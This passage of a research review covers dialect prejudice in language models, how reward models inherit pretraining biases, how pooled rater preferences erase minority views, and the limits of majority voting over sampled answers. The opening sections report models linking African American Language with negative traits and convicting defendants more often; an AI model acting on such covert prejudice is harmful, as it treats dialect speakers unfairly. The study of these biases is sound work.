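The best evidence for prejudice comes from ordinary language models. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested 12 models, the newest being GPT-4. They put each tweet, either AAL or Mainstream, into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared how probable different adjectives were as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race.

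The models associated AAL with adjectives such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". These associations were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that people had reported in a series of experiments going back to 1933. When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the models' answers were much more positive. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models returned a conviction 68.7% of the time when the text was in AAL and 62.1% when it was in Mainstream English.

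Low likelihood does not explain these results well. Larger models predicted AAL better but had stronger negative associations with it. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with added noise, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against non-standard text adequately explained their findings.

Training on human feedback doesn't seem to remove the prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had this training, and rated the adjectives each model produced on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from 0.22 to 1.05 for direct questions about African Americans, but did not change significantly for AAL text (−1.15 to −1.03). This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that the feedback changed the model's direct answers about race and not its associations with dialect.

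*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found similar associations in three newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness, and generally gave the AAL versions lower ratings for good traits and higher ratings for bad ones.

The rating gaps between the two dialect versions of a tweet usually grew when a model rated both together, and in DeepSeek-V3 the effect sizes rose by an average of 52%. This is a concern for developers who use language models to choose between two replies. Naming each tweet's dialect often widened the gaps in side-by-side ratings further. Kondapally and colleagues also trained the Llama model to give both versions the same ratings, but this reduced the gap for only some traits and was less reliable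 for side-by-side ratings.

The largest gaps were in ratings of how articulate, incoherent or unsophisticated the tweets were. These gaps may partly reflect poor comprehension or the tweets' informality, because Kondapally and colleagues asked the models to rate the text rather than its writer.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, compared four varieties of English in ten open models. They measured how strongly each variety made the models associate a tenant, neighbour or roommate with negative adjectives:

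| Variety | Average perplexity | Change in log-probability of negative adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Standard English | 46 | −0.17 |
| Mainstream English | 71 | 0 (baseline) |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 195 | +0.12 |
| AAL | 243 | +0.15 |

Less predictable varieties had more negative associations, with a correlation of 0.92. But this correlation is based on four data points, and the two least predictable varieties are also the two with the least prestige, so it can't separate the effect of low likelihood from that of prejudice. A language model wrote the sentences in both Nigerian varieties, which may have made them easier for other models to predict.

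The models associated AAL with "shady" and "unstable", and Nigerian Pidgin with "corrupt" and "foreign". Low likelihood does not obviously explain these differences, but existing stereotypes could. However, Nigerian Pidgin also made "loud" and "quiet" more likely by almost the same amount, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. All the effects were small, with average shifts 1.03 to 1.51 times as large as those from trivial changes, such as replacing "likes red" with "likes blue".

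These three studies make it likely that language models have learned prejudices about dialect that the low likelihood of dialect text doesn't fully explain. They did not measure reward scores, so they can't show how much these prejudices affect a reward model.

### What a reward model inherits

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further on comparisons between responses. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, showed that some of the original model's value biases can survive this training. They didn't study dialect, but the original model's associations with African American Language (AAL) could carry over in the same way.

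Christian and colleagues gave ten reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual freedom and achievement, while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models in the study showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

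They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical comparisons. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. When they varied the amount of data, about 100,000 comparisons or more seemed necessary to offset the gap. Even then, these reward models still differed from ones built on a third model family, Qwen.

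A reward model could therefore score AAL unfairly even if its raters had no bias against the dialect. This seems especially likely when the comparisons contain very little AAL, because training then includes few examples that could correct what the model learned earlier. Researchers could test this by training reward models from the same starting point on comparisons with different amounts of AAL. If the unfairness disappeared as AAL was added, adding AAL to the preference data would be a remedy.

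### Which dialect a chatbot should use

A higher score for Mainstream replies is not necessarily a fault. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sarah Finch and colleagues in which AAL speakers judged a chatbot that used AAL to be less trustworthy and less appropriate for its role than one that used Mainstream English. Similarly, participants in the survey by Sandoval and colleagues tended to prefer Mainstream English as the default but wanted a choice.

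These preferences are about how a chatbot writes, so they don't justify reward models being worse at judging replies to AAL speakers. Mire and colleagues also cite research in which some AAL speakers said they were frustrated at having to switch to Mainstream English to get good results.

Even a modest penalty on AAL replies could take away users' choice to receive them. Suppose a user asks for a reply in AAL, and the reference model would comply 80% of the time. If the reward model scores AAL replies half a point lower and nothing else in the reward offsets this, training with β at 0.1 would reduce that to 2.6%. A reward model that reflected what these speakers wanted could favour Mainstream English by default, but it would have to score an AAL reply higher when the user had asked for one.

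## How minority viewpoints fare when preferences are pooled

Developers usually pool the choices of many raters to train one reward model, and the effect on a minority depends on whether the raters disagree about facts or values. If eight of ten raters prefer a reply that gives the wrong dose of a drug, the other two are right, and a reward model that follows the majority has learned an error. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a disagreement about values, in which a user tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people prefer a reply that refers to their faith, and others prefer a secular one. Neither group is mistaken, so the concern is whether the trained model ever gives the smaller group the reply it wants.

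### How one score hides disagreement

A reward model gives a response the same score whoever is asking. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that fitting the model to pooled comparisons recovers an average of the preferences of different groups of raters, weighted by each group's share of the data. Suppose 80% of the raters always prefer response A and 20% always prefer B. The reward model learns that A wins 80% of the time, which is also what it would learn if every rater chose A 80% of the time.

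*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In its example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of the company's customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms poorer students a lot.

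Suppose 80% of users lose one point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it is then worth 3.2 points on average. But a comparison records only which reply a person prefers, so 80% of comparisons go against mentioning the grant, and the reward model scores the reply that mentions it 1.39 points lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also prove that pooling does rank responses by average benefit if the disagreement is random noise that affects every response in the same way, so pooling is much safer when raters are careless than when they want different things.

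### Pooled choices as a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues' main result is that a reward model fitted to pooled choices ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that a rater prefers it to another candidate. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give any score to any response.

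*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. When the Bradley-Terry formula fits the data as well as it can, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores and the win rates rank the responses in the same order.

The top response under this rule need not be the one that most people rank first. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. The table counts how many of the five prefer each colour to each of the others:

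| | Over red | Over green | Over blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Three of the five people rank blue first, so blue beats every other colour head to head, but red has the highest total. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put red about 0.31 points above blue. The reward model therefore predicts that people choose red over blue 58% of the time, though they actually choose blue 60% of the time. If a language model starts equally likely to name each colour, training with β at 0.1 makes it name red about 95% of the time.

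This outcome isn't obviously unfair. Two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last, and here the rule favours red, the minority's first choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count rewards responses that most people find acceptable and penalises divisive ones. The usual criticism is that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

A more serious problem is that the result depends on which candidates the raters see. Without green, blue beats red three votes to two. Adding green changes the winner, even though everyone prefers red to green. In practice, the candidates come from a language model, so a response scores well by beating whatever that model usually writes. Halpern and colleagues warn that adding several paraphrases of one answer can change the scores of the others, even though the paraphrases add no information about what people want.

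Raters could also exploit the rule. If the three people who prefer blue said they liked red least, the totals would be six for blue, five for green and four for red, and blue would win.

Real reward models may not follow the Borda count exactly. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a later proof that training follows majority preferences between pairs of responses if a single rater labels each comparison. A real reward model must also score responses that no one has compared, using features they share with other responses. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model can then rank two responses in the wrong order even when every rater agrees on the right order.

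### Labels decided by majority vote

Before fitting the reward model, some developers collect several judgements of each pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice as the label, which removes the disagreement. Halpern and colleagues report that this is common and that it replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the colour example, blue wins two contests and red wins one, so blue now comes first.

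Majority labels are useful because they correct careless mistakes. If five raters each judge a factual claim correctly 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. But a majority vote also removes consistent dissent. If the same two of five raters prefer the religious reply to every message about grief, they lose every vote, and the training data don't record their disagreement. The same happens if the two dissenters are the only doctors on the panel and the question is about a drug.

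Majority labels also exaggerate how strongly people prefer the winner. When the data include every vote, a 60 to 40 split gives the winner a lead of 0.41 points. The same split looks like a unanimous choice if the data include only the majority label, and the winner's lead then grows until some other part of the training limits it.

### When the reference model outweighs the raters

Even a reward model that records everyone's preferences accurately can produce a language model that does not reflect them. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trace this to the KL penalty. The best model under the penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), as the section on familiar text derived. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, exp(r) is proportional to a response's share of the public's preference. With β at 1,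 then,

trained probability ∝ reference probability × preference share.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, while 40% of the public prefers A and 60% prefers B. Multiplying the two figures for each answer gives 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for A and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for B. After rescaling, the trained model gives A about 86% of the time and B about 14%, so the answer most people prefer is the rare one.

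The answer that the reference model favours may be the view of a human majority, a human minority or neither. The result also depends heavily on β. This table keeps the public split at 40 for A and 60 for B:

| Reference model, A/B | Trained model, β = 1 | Trained model, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 86/14 | 14/86 |
| 50/50 | 40/60 | 2/98 |
| 10/90 | 7/93 | 0.2/99.8 |

With the weaker penalty, training exaggerates the majority's preference. Even when the reference model is neutral, the trained model gives the answer preferred by 40% of the public only 2% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard training can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude. But Skobelev and colleagues caution that whether the trained model's answers are more concentrated than people's depends on the reward, the reference model and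 the human answers used for comparison.

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which the trained model virtually ignores minority preferences. The trained model's probability of giving an answer is a multiple of the reference model's, so an answer the reference model never gives stays at zero, however many people prefer it.

Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided reference models are by sampling pairs of responses to the same prompt from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suggest that length may be the cause. If each token has a probability of about one half, a response that is 20 tokens longer is about a million times less probable. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about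 opinions, especially since a model can express one opinion in thousands of ways. A lopsided split between two particular texts doesn't mean that the model's responses nearly always take the same side.

### Matching the split in preferences

The KL penalty does two jobs, as *Diverse Preference Learning* points out. Written out, it is

−β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β E[log π_ref] + β × entropy of π.

The first term rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability, and the second rewards variety. That paper's method, Soft Preference Learning, weights the two terms separately. Xiao and colleagues' correction, preference matching, drops the first term and gives the second, the entropy, a weight of one. The model that maximises this objective produces each response with probability proportional to exp(r), so it reproduces a 40 to 60 split in public preferences regardless of the reference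 model's probabilities.

Used alone, this correction produces unnatural text, because the reference model no longer keeps the output close to ordinary language. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply it only to responses whose reference probability is above a threshold and keep the usual penalty for the rest. A response must still be typical enough to count as natural, but among natural responses, typicality no longer affects how often the model should give each one.

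They measured the mismatch between each language model's preferences and its reward model's, with zero meaning a perfect match. These are their headline comparisons:

| | Standard training | Preference matching |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (β = 1): mismatch | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Average response length | 108 | 254 |
| Perplexity | 4.82 | 5.64 |
| OPT-1.3B (β = 0.1): mismatch | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| Average response length | 110 | 229 |
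| Perplexity | 6.81 | 7.08 |

The mismatch fell by 29% and 41%, but responses became more than twice as long. Output entropy also fell in both models, which is surprising because the method rewards entropy. The target is the reward model rather than the public, so a better match helps a minority only if the reward model accurately represents that minority's preferences.

Matching is also the wrong goal for factual questions. If 40% of people believe something false, a perfectly matched model would assert it 40% of the time.

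### Whose opinions models reflect

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with the US public on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from opinion polls. For each question, the probabilities that a model assigned to the options were compared with the answers of the whole public and of 60 demographic groups. Every group's answers were closer to the public's than any model's were.

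Training on human feedback made OpenAI's models less representative. The base model davinci scored 0.772 for how well it represented very conservative people and 0.774 for liberals, while the later text-davinci-003, which had this training, scored 0.661 and 0.721. The later model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and its answers resembled the most common answers among liberals and moderates. It represented even liberals poorly because it left out their disagreements with each other. All nine models matched people over 65, widowed people and frequent worshippers relatively badly. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group helped a little, but some groups were still represented better than others.

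Those models are now several generations old, but later work has found related problems. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) applied a similar measure to reward models. Their match to respondents' overall opinions ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, so a developer's choice of reward model matters a lot. The reward models were fairly consistent in which groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

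Zhang, Milli and colleagues compared 21 models with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts and prepared responses that favoured opposing values, such as tradition versus secular reasoning, or physical and economic security versus self-expression. Each person chose among four responses to each of 20 prompts. The models answered the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o judged which values their answers expressed.

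People in every country varied widely, with the largest number near the middle. In English, almost all the models' average scores fell on the side of secular reasoning and self-expression, in a region that included only 41% of the people. The gap was smaller in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' answers leaned more towards tradition and security. The comparison may overstate the difference, because the researchers gave people options written to be far apart, while nothing similar prompted the models to take sides.

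This uniformity also limits what a reward model can learn. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four candidate responses in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. In the other sets, people who would have preferred such a response could not choose it, so the data did not record their preference. When the researchers asked one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. Training on that model's candidates taught the preferences much better than training on ordinary samples from 21 models. The models could already write the rarer responses but seldom did by default.

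The most recent of these studies, *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models can imitate particular groups. It uses answers from the World Values Survey on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. The researchers divided the respondents into as many as 687 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and had models answer as a member of each group. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra and open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families.

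In these tests, the median accuracy score, which measures how close the model's answers are to each group's answers, was about 0.83. The median structure score, which measures whether groups that resemble each other in the survey also do so in the model's answers, was about 0.06, where 0 means no relationship. Even when a model's answers differed between groups as much as the survey answers did, the differences were usually between the wrong groups. Some groups are probably small, and chance variation in their survey answers would lower the structure score even for an excellent model. But a score this close to zero suggests that a developer shouldn't use these models in place of minority raters.

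Training a model on a country's survey answers can bring it closer to the country's average answer without better representing the people who differ from that average. Training on Mexican data improved the match to the average Mexican answer by 0.038, but the overall score for Mexican groups, which combines accuracy, structure and the amount of variation, fell by 0.010.

### A separate reward model for each group

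Chakraborty and colleagues tested how badly a single reward model serves a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences and varied the groups' relative sizes:

| Majority : minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 : 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 : 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 : 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority by only two to one, the reward model predicted the minority's choices no better than chance, and most of the damage had already occurred.

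Their method trains several reward models without labels showing which group each rater belongs to. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters, and repeats. In their tests, all the raters were in the right group after four rounds. At each step of training the language model, the method finds the group with the lowest reward and raises that group's reward. This follows the egalitarian principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible.

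On one set of preferences, the resulting model beat its starting point in 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A single reward model trained on groups in a ratio of ten to one gave 55.1% for the majority and 45.1% for the minority. The new method had learned from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on equal groups, which gave 56% and 52%. By that comparison, the worse-off group gained about 1 to 5.5 percentage points across three sets of preferences. The tests used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 also judged the results, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

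The method works best when one response can satisfy both groups. In a smaller experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. Training with the single reward model produced long positive reviews, while the new method produced short positive ones. A reply can't be both religious and secular in the way that a review can be both short and positive.

Raising the lowest reward also ignores how large each group is, so a hundredth of the population can have as much influence as the rest. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes giving each group influence in proportion to its size. Another alternative, Nash learning, trains directly on head-to-head preferences without a reward score. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that it finds any response that beats every other one, which standard training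 can miss. In the colour example, a model trained this way would always answer blue, which corrects the Borda result but gives the other two people nothing.

### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep one reward model but have it predict a distribution of scores for each response. They train it so that a score drawn from the preferred response's distribution is likely to exceed one drawn from the rejected response's. A wide distribution indicates that people disagreed about the response or judged it by different standards.

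They tested the method on comparisons in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The reward model's training data did not show which criterion each rater had used. One version of the method still detected the conflict, attributing 47% of the variation in scores to hidden context when it learned from both sets of data, compared with 11% for the helpfulness data alone and 23% for the harmlessness data alone.

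The predicted range also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of these prompts. Another version of the new method preferred it for 32.1% when it used average scores, but for only 13.4% when it scored each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted range. Its accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, two points below the standard model's.

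This cautious scoring suits safety better than pluralism, because it penalises any response that divides raters, including one that a minority values highly and the majority dislikes. To help a minority, a developer would have to use the predicted range differently, for example to find prompts that need several kinds of answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading the responses with wide ranges before deciding how to handle them.

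### Choosing which groups and views to represent

All the group-based remedies require someone to decide which groups count. Researchers choose the categories used in surveys, and the available tools can narrow the choice further. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tested ten groups because an existing system had versions for those ten. Germans were one group, all of Latin America was another, and no group included anyone under 30. Chakraborty and colleagues avoided demographic labels by grouping raters according to their choices, but they still fixed the number of groups at two. A minority within either group could disappear just as it does in a single pool.

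Developers could at least collect data that make the groups easier to identify. Halpern and colleagues report that, in some theoretical models, two comparisons from each rater instead of one are enough to recover the different types of rater and how common each type is. This requires developers to record which judgements came from the same person, and anonymous pooling discards that information.

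Better representation is not always desirable. Santurkar and colleagues give racist views as an example of opinions that a model should perhaps not match, and they warn against treating their scores as a target. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly note that giving more weight to intense preferences would help students who need the Pell Grant, but would also give more influence to people with dangerous and extreme views.

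Many disputes also combine facts with values. Whether a vaccine prevents a disease is a factual question, and whether a government should require it is partly a question of values. A model that reflected the public's split over requiring the vaccine could represent people fairly, but one that reflected the split over whether it prevents the disease would give some users false medical information.

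## Choosing the most common answer

An unpopular answer to a question of values can be as good as a popular one, but when a question has one right answer, popularity can be useful evidence of correctness. This is why people take a majority vote among a model's sampled answers. The vote fails if the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

Wang and colleagues, who introduced this method in 2022, showed a model a few worked examples, sampled 40 solutions to each new problem and chose the most common final answer. Google's PaLM model solved 56.5% of a set of school arithmetic problems when it wrote one solution, using the most probable token at each step. It solved 74.4% when the most common of 40 answers was used. The method needs no extra training and no second model, but it can't supply an answer that the model never gives. The smallest model in the study scored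 zero with either method on a task that involved joining the last letters of words.

### The jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose three people choose between two options, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

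A majority vote amplifies whatever tendency the voters already have. If three independent voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, that falls to 35.2%. With 101 voters, the figures are about 98% and 2%. This amplification matters even more when developers use agreement as a training reward (see "Training a model on its own most likely answers").

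The theorem requires independent errors. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) object in *Minority Sentinel* that language models violate this condition because they learn from similar text. This is a good objection to a panel of different models, but repeated samples from one model are independent once the question is fixed. The problem with repeated samples is that p changes from question to question.

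The theorem guarantees near-perfect results from a large vote only if a single answer is right more than half the time on each question, not just on average. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and a single answer is right 90% of the time on each question in one half of the set and 30% of the time on each question in the other half. Its average accuracy is 60%. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the easier half and 0% on the harder half, so voting lowers the average from 60% toward 50%.

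When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with much less than half the votes. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) states the condition: what matters is whether the right answer is more probable than every other single answer. In both rows of this invented example, one sample is right 30% of the time:

| Wrong answers | Chance that a vote among 100 samples is right |
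|---|---|
| Seven, with 10% each | Over 99% |
| One with 40%, three with 10% each | About 11% |

With still more samples, the second figure falls towards zero.

### How reasoning affects shared errors

Althoubi found that Qwen3's wrong answers coincided more often when its written reasoning was switched on. Qwen3's weights were the same in both modes, so differences in training could not explain the result. The full study drew eight answers to each of 1,171 problems from each of eight model configurations.

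Althoubi's measure is the collision index. If a model gives n wrong answers to a problem, and n_a of them are the particular answer a, then

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. This is the chance that two of the wrong answers, picked at random, are the same. For instance, if five of the eight attempts are wrong and give 12, 12, 12, 7 and 9, then C is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4), or 0.3.

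The increases in the ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks) ranged from 0.035 to 0.431, with a median of 0.133. Four of the ten confidence intervals include zero, so the main evidence is that the index rose in all ten comparisons. With reasoning, a model also gets fewer and harder problems wrong, which could have produced the increase. But when Althoubi kept only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, the index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

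More collisions should make voting less useful, but overall they reduced its benefit only slightly. If most of the eight answers are right, the vote is almost always right, however similar the wrong answers are. Shared errors matter on problems where fewer than half the answers are right. Averaged over the ten comparisons, reasoning reduced the share of such problems from 36.9% to 13.6%.

On the set of 500 maths problems, voting removed about a quarter of the errors that models make when they answer once, for both the four reasoning models and the four others. There was some sign of a drawback on problems that the model got right at least once but less than half the time. The vote picked the right answer on 9.8% of these for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, but there were too few such problems to be sure of the difference.

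### Giving confident answers more weight

Althoubi tested seven ways to give an answer more weight when the model seems more certain of it, using signals such as the probability of the answer's tokens, the length of the reasoning and the number of hedging words. Across eight model configurations and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, five looked significant, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time.

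A measurement in Bahuguna's *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) suggests why. For each multiple-choice answer from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, Bahuguna calculated how much higher the log-probability of the chosen letter was than that of the next-best letter. Over all questions, this margin exceeded 10 nats for 82.0% of right answers and 76.2% of wrong ones. But when the model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, their margins did not differ detectably.

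Even answers that disagreed with the model's own majority had a median margin of at least 20.4 nats, or odds of hundreds of millions to one over the next most likely letter. The model's confidence therefore gave some indication of which questions were easy, but not of which of its conflicting answers to believe. Bahuguna interprets this to mean that the reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes the letter.

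This may also explain why a higher answer log-probability counted towards error in the smaller Qwen3 model when reasoning was on. The probability could reflect how firmly the reasoning had settled on an answer, right or wrong. However, log-probability was weighted alongside five other signals in the formula, including agreement, so the result doesn't show that log-probability alone would identify wrong answers.

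Other signals have worked better on other tasks. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to rank a model's sampled answers using five features, including how frequent an answer was, how close its meaning was to the average answer, and how similar the lines of reasoning behind it were. On questions about people and things in Wikipedia, the program did better with 18 samples than plain voting did with 99. When both used 99 samples, the program's relative gain in accuracy over plain voting was 6.8% on those questions and 8.0% on questions that combine several facts, but only 3.6% on maths problems.

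Part of the gain on factual questions may come from names written in different ways, which a plain vote counts as separate answers even though they mean nearly the same thing. Most of the features still measure typicality, so the method improves the measure of what is common more than it replaces it. The program also had to learn from questions with known answers.

### Why voting can hurt most questions and still raise accuracy

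Bahuguna's main experiment used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question at least 64 times. Bahuguna compared the accuracy of a single answer with that of a vote among 64. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. But it raised overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

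Both results can be true because the gains can be larger than the losses. Here is an invented set of ten questions:

| | Six hard questions | Four easier questions | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 10% right | 60% right | 30% right |
| Vote among very many answers | 0% right | 100% right | 40% right |

Voting lowers accuracy on six of the ten questions but raises the average by ten points.

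The count of six exaggerates the harm. On each hard question, a user who sampled one answer would have had only a 10% chance of being right, and voting reduces that to zero. A fall from 47% to zero is much worse but would add the same amount to the count. For someone who asks many questions of similar importance, the change in average accuracy is a better measure of the harm.

Llama's figure is also less surprising because its single answers were barely better than guesses. If a model's most common answer to each four-option question is unrelated to the truth, that answer is wrong on 75% of questions. Voting lowers accuracy on all of those questions that the model sometimes answers correctly.

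The overall gain also depends on the mix of questions. Bahuguna explored the data on 47 questions and kept 151 to confirm the findings. On the 151, Qwen was right 31.8% of the time with or without voting, so the rise in its overall score came from the other 47, which were easier.

Voting would be more useful if developers could tell in advance which questions it will hurt. Someone who knew the right answers could have raised Qwen's accuracy to 48.6% by choosing the best number of samples for each question, although this figure is probably about four points too high because the same samples were used to choose the number and to measure accuracy. Bahuguna tried a rule that doesn't require knowing the answers, which was to stop if at least six of the first eight answers agreed and otherwise take all 64. It scored 36.8%, about the same as always taking 64.

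The rule failed because agreement was weak evidence of correctness on these questions. When at least 75% of Qwen's answers agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama, the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than when its answers agreed less.

These are small, older models, but newer ones also repeat their errors. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study by a different Zhang and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. The models answered about nine in ten correctly. Of their errors, 60% were on questions where their answers stayed at least 80% consistent when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

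### When to override the vote

If the vote is wrong, the right answer may be among the losing answers, or the model may not have produced it. In Ma and Zhang's test of three open reasoning models on competition maths problems, the right answer was among the 16 samples in 87.7% of cases, and the vote chose it in 78.4%. Choosing better among the samples could therefore raise accuracy by at most 9.3 percentage points, which would correct 43% of the wrong votes. To correct the other 57%, the model would have to generate new answers.

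Ma and Zhang then obtained eight more answers to each problem and replaced the vote if enough of them agreed on something else. The new answers came from more reasoning by the same model, from programs that the same model wrote and a computer ran, or from a different model. The table shows some of the results per 100 cases. The counts of spoiled votes in the last two rows follow from the reported rescues and changes in accuracy:

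| Source of the new answers | Agreement required | Wrong votes corrected | Right votes spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 5 of 8 | 2.81 | 0.67 |
| Programs | 6 of 8 | 2.59 | 0 |
| Programs | 8 of 8 | 1.70 | 0 |
| A more accurate model | 5 of 8 | 9.04 | 0.45 |
| A more accurate model | 8 of 8 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

More reasoning by the same model changed only about one vote in 100, even when five matching answers were enough to change a vote. When the original vote was wrong, the new answers split 60% of the time and agreed on the same wrong answer 31% of the time.

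Programs did better, perhaps because running code avoids some of the slips a model makes in written calculation. But a program can run perfectly and still solve the wrong problem, so running it doesn't fully verify the answer. The rule also still relies on agreement, now among programs.

Help from a more accurate model corrected the most errors, but it was no better than using that model alone. With Qwen3-30B as the helper and five matching answers required, the weakest model's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 83.6%, compared with 84.2% for Qwen3-30B's own vote. Help from a less accurate model lowered accuracy by 1.19 points at the same threshold, though this could be due to chance.

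He and colleagues had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions over two rounds and then vote. The models split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 25.5% of those. Always siding with the dissenter would therefore have been a poor rule. Asking another language model to judge the debate lowered accuracy.

A small classifier did help when trained on features of the debate, such as whether the dissenter had offered new arguments. When overturning a vote changed whether the answer was right, it corrected a wrong answer 81.2% of the time. This figure may be too high, because He and colleagues chose the classifier's cutoff for each benchmark using its predictions on that benchmark.

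Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a language model to read several solutions and write a final answer. They rewarded it for correct answers and included problems where only a minority of the solutions were right. The model did better than both majority voting and selection by reward models. Like the classifier, it had to learn from questions with known answers.

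### Why a right answer can be rare

One reason is that the right answer may be improbable text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 tasks with a fixed procedure, where the answer's probability as text should make no difference. In one task, the model had to decode messages by shifting every letter by a set number of places. It decoded 51% correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

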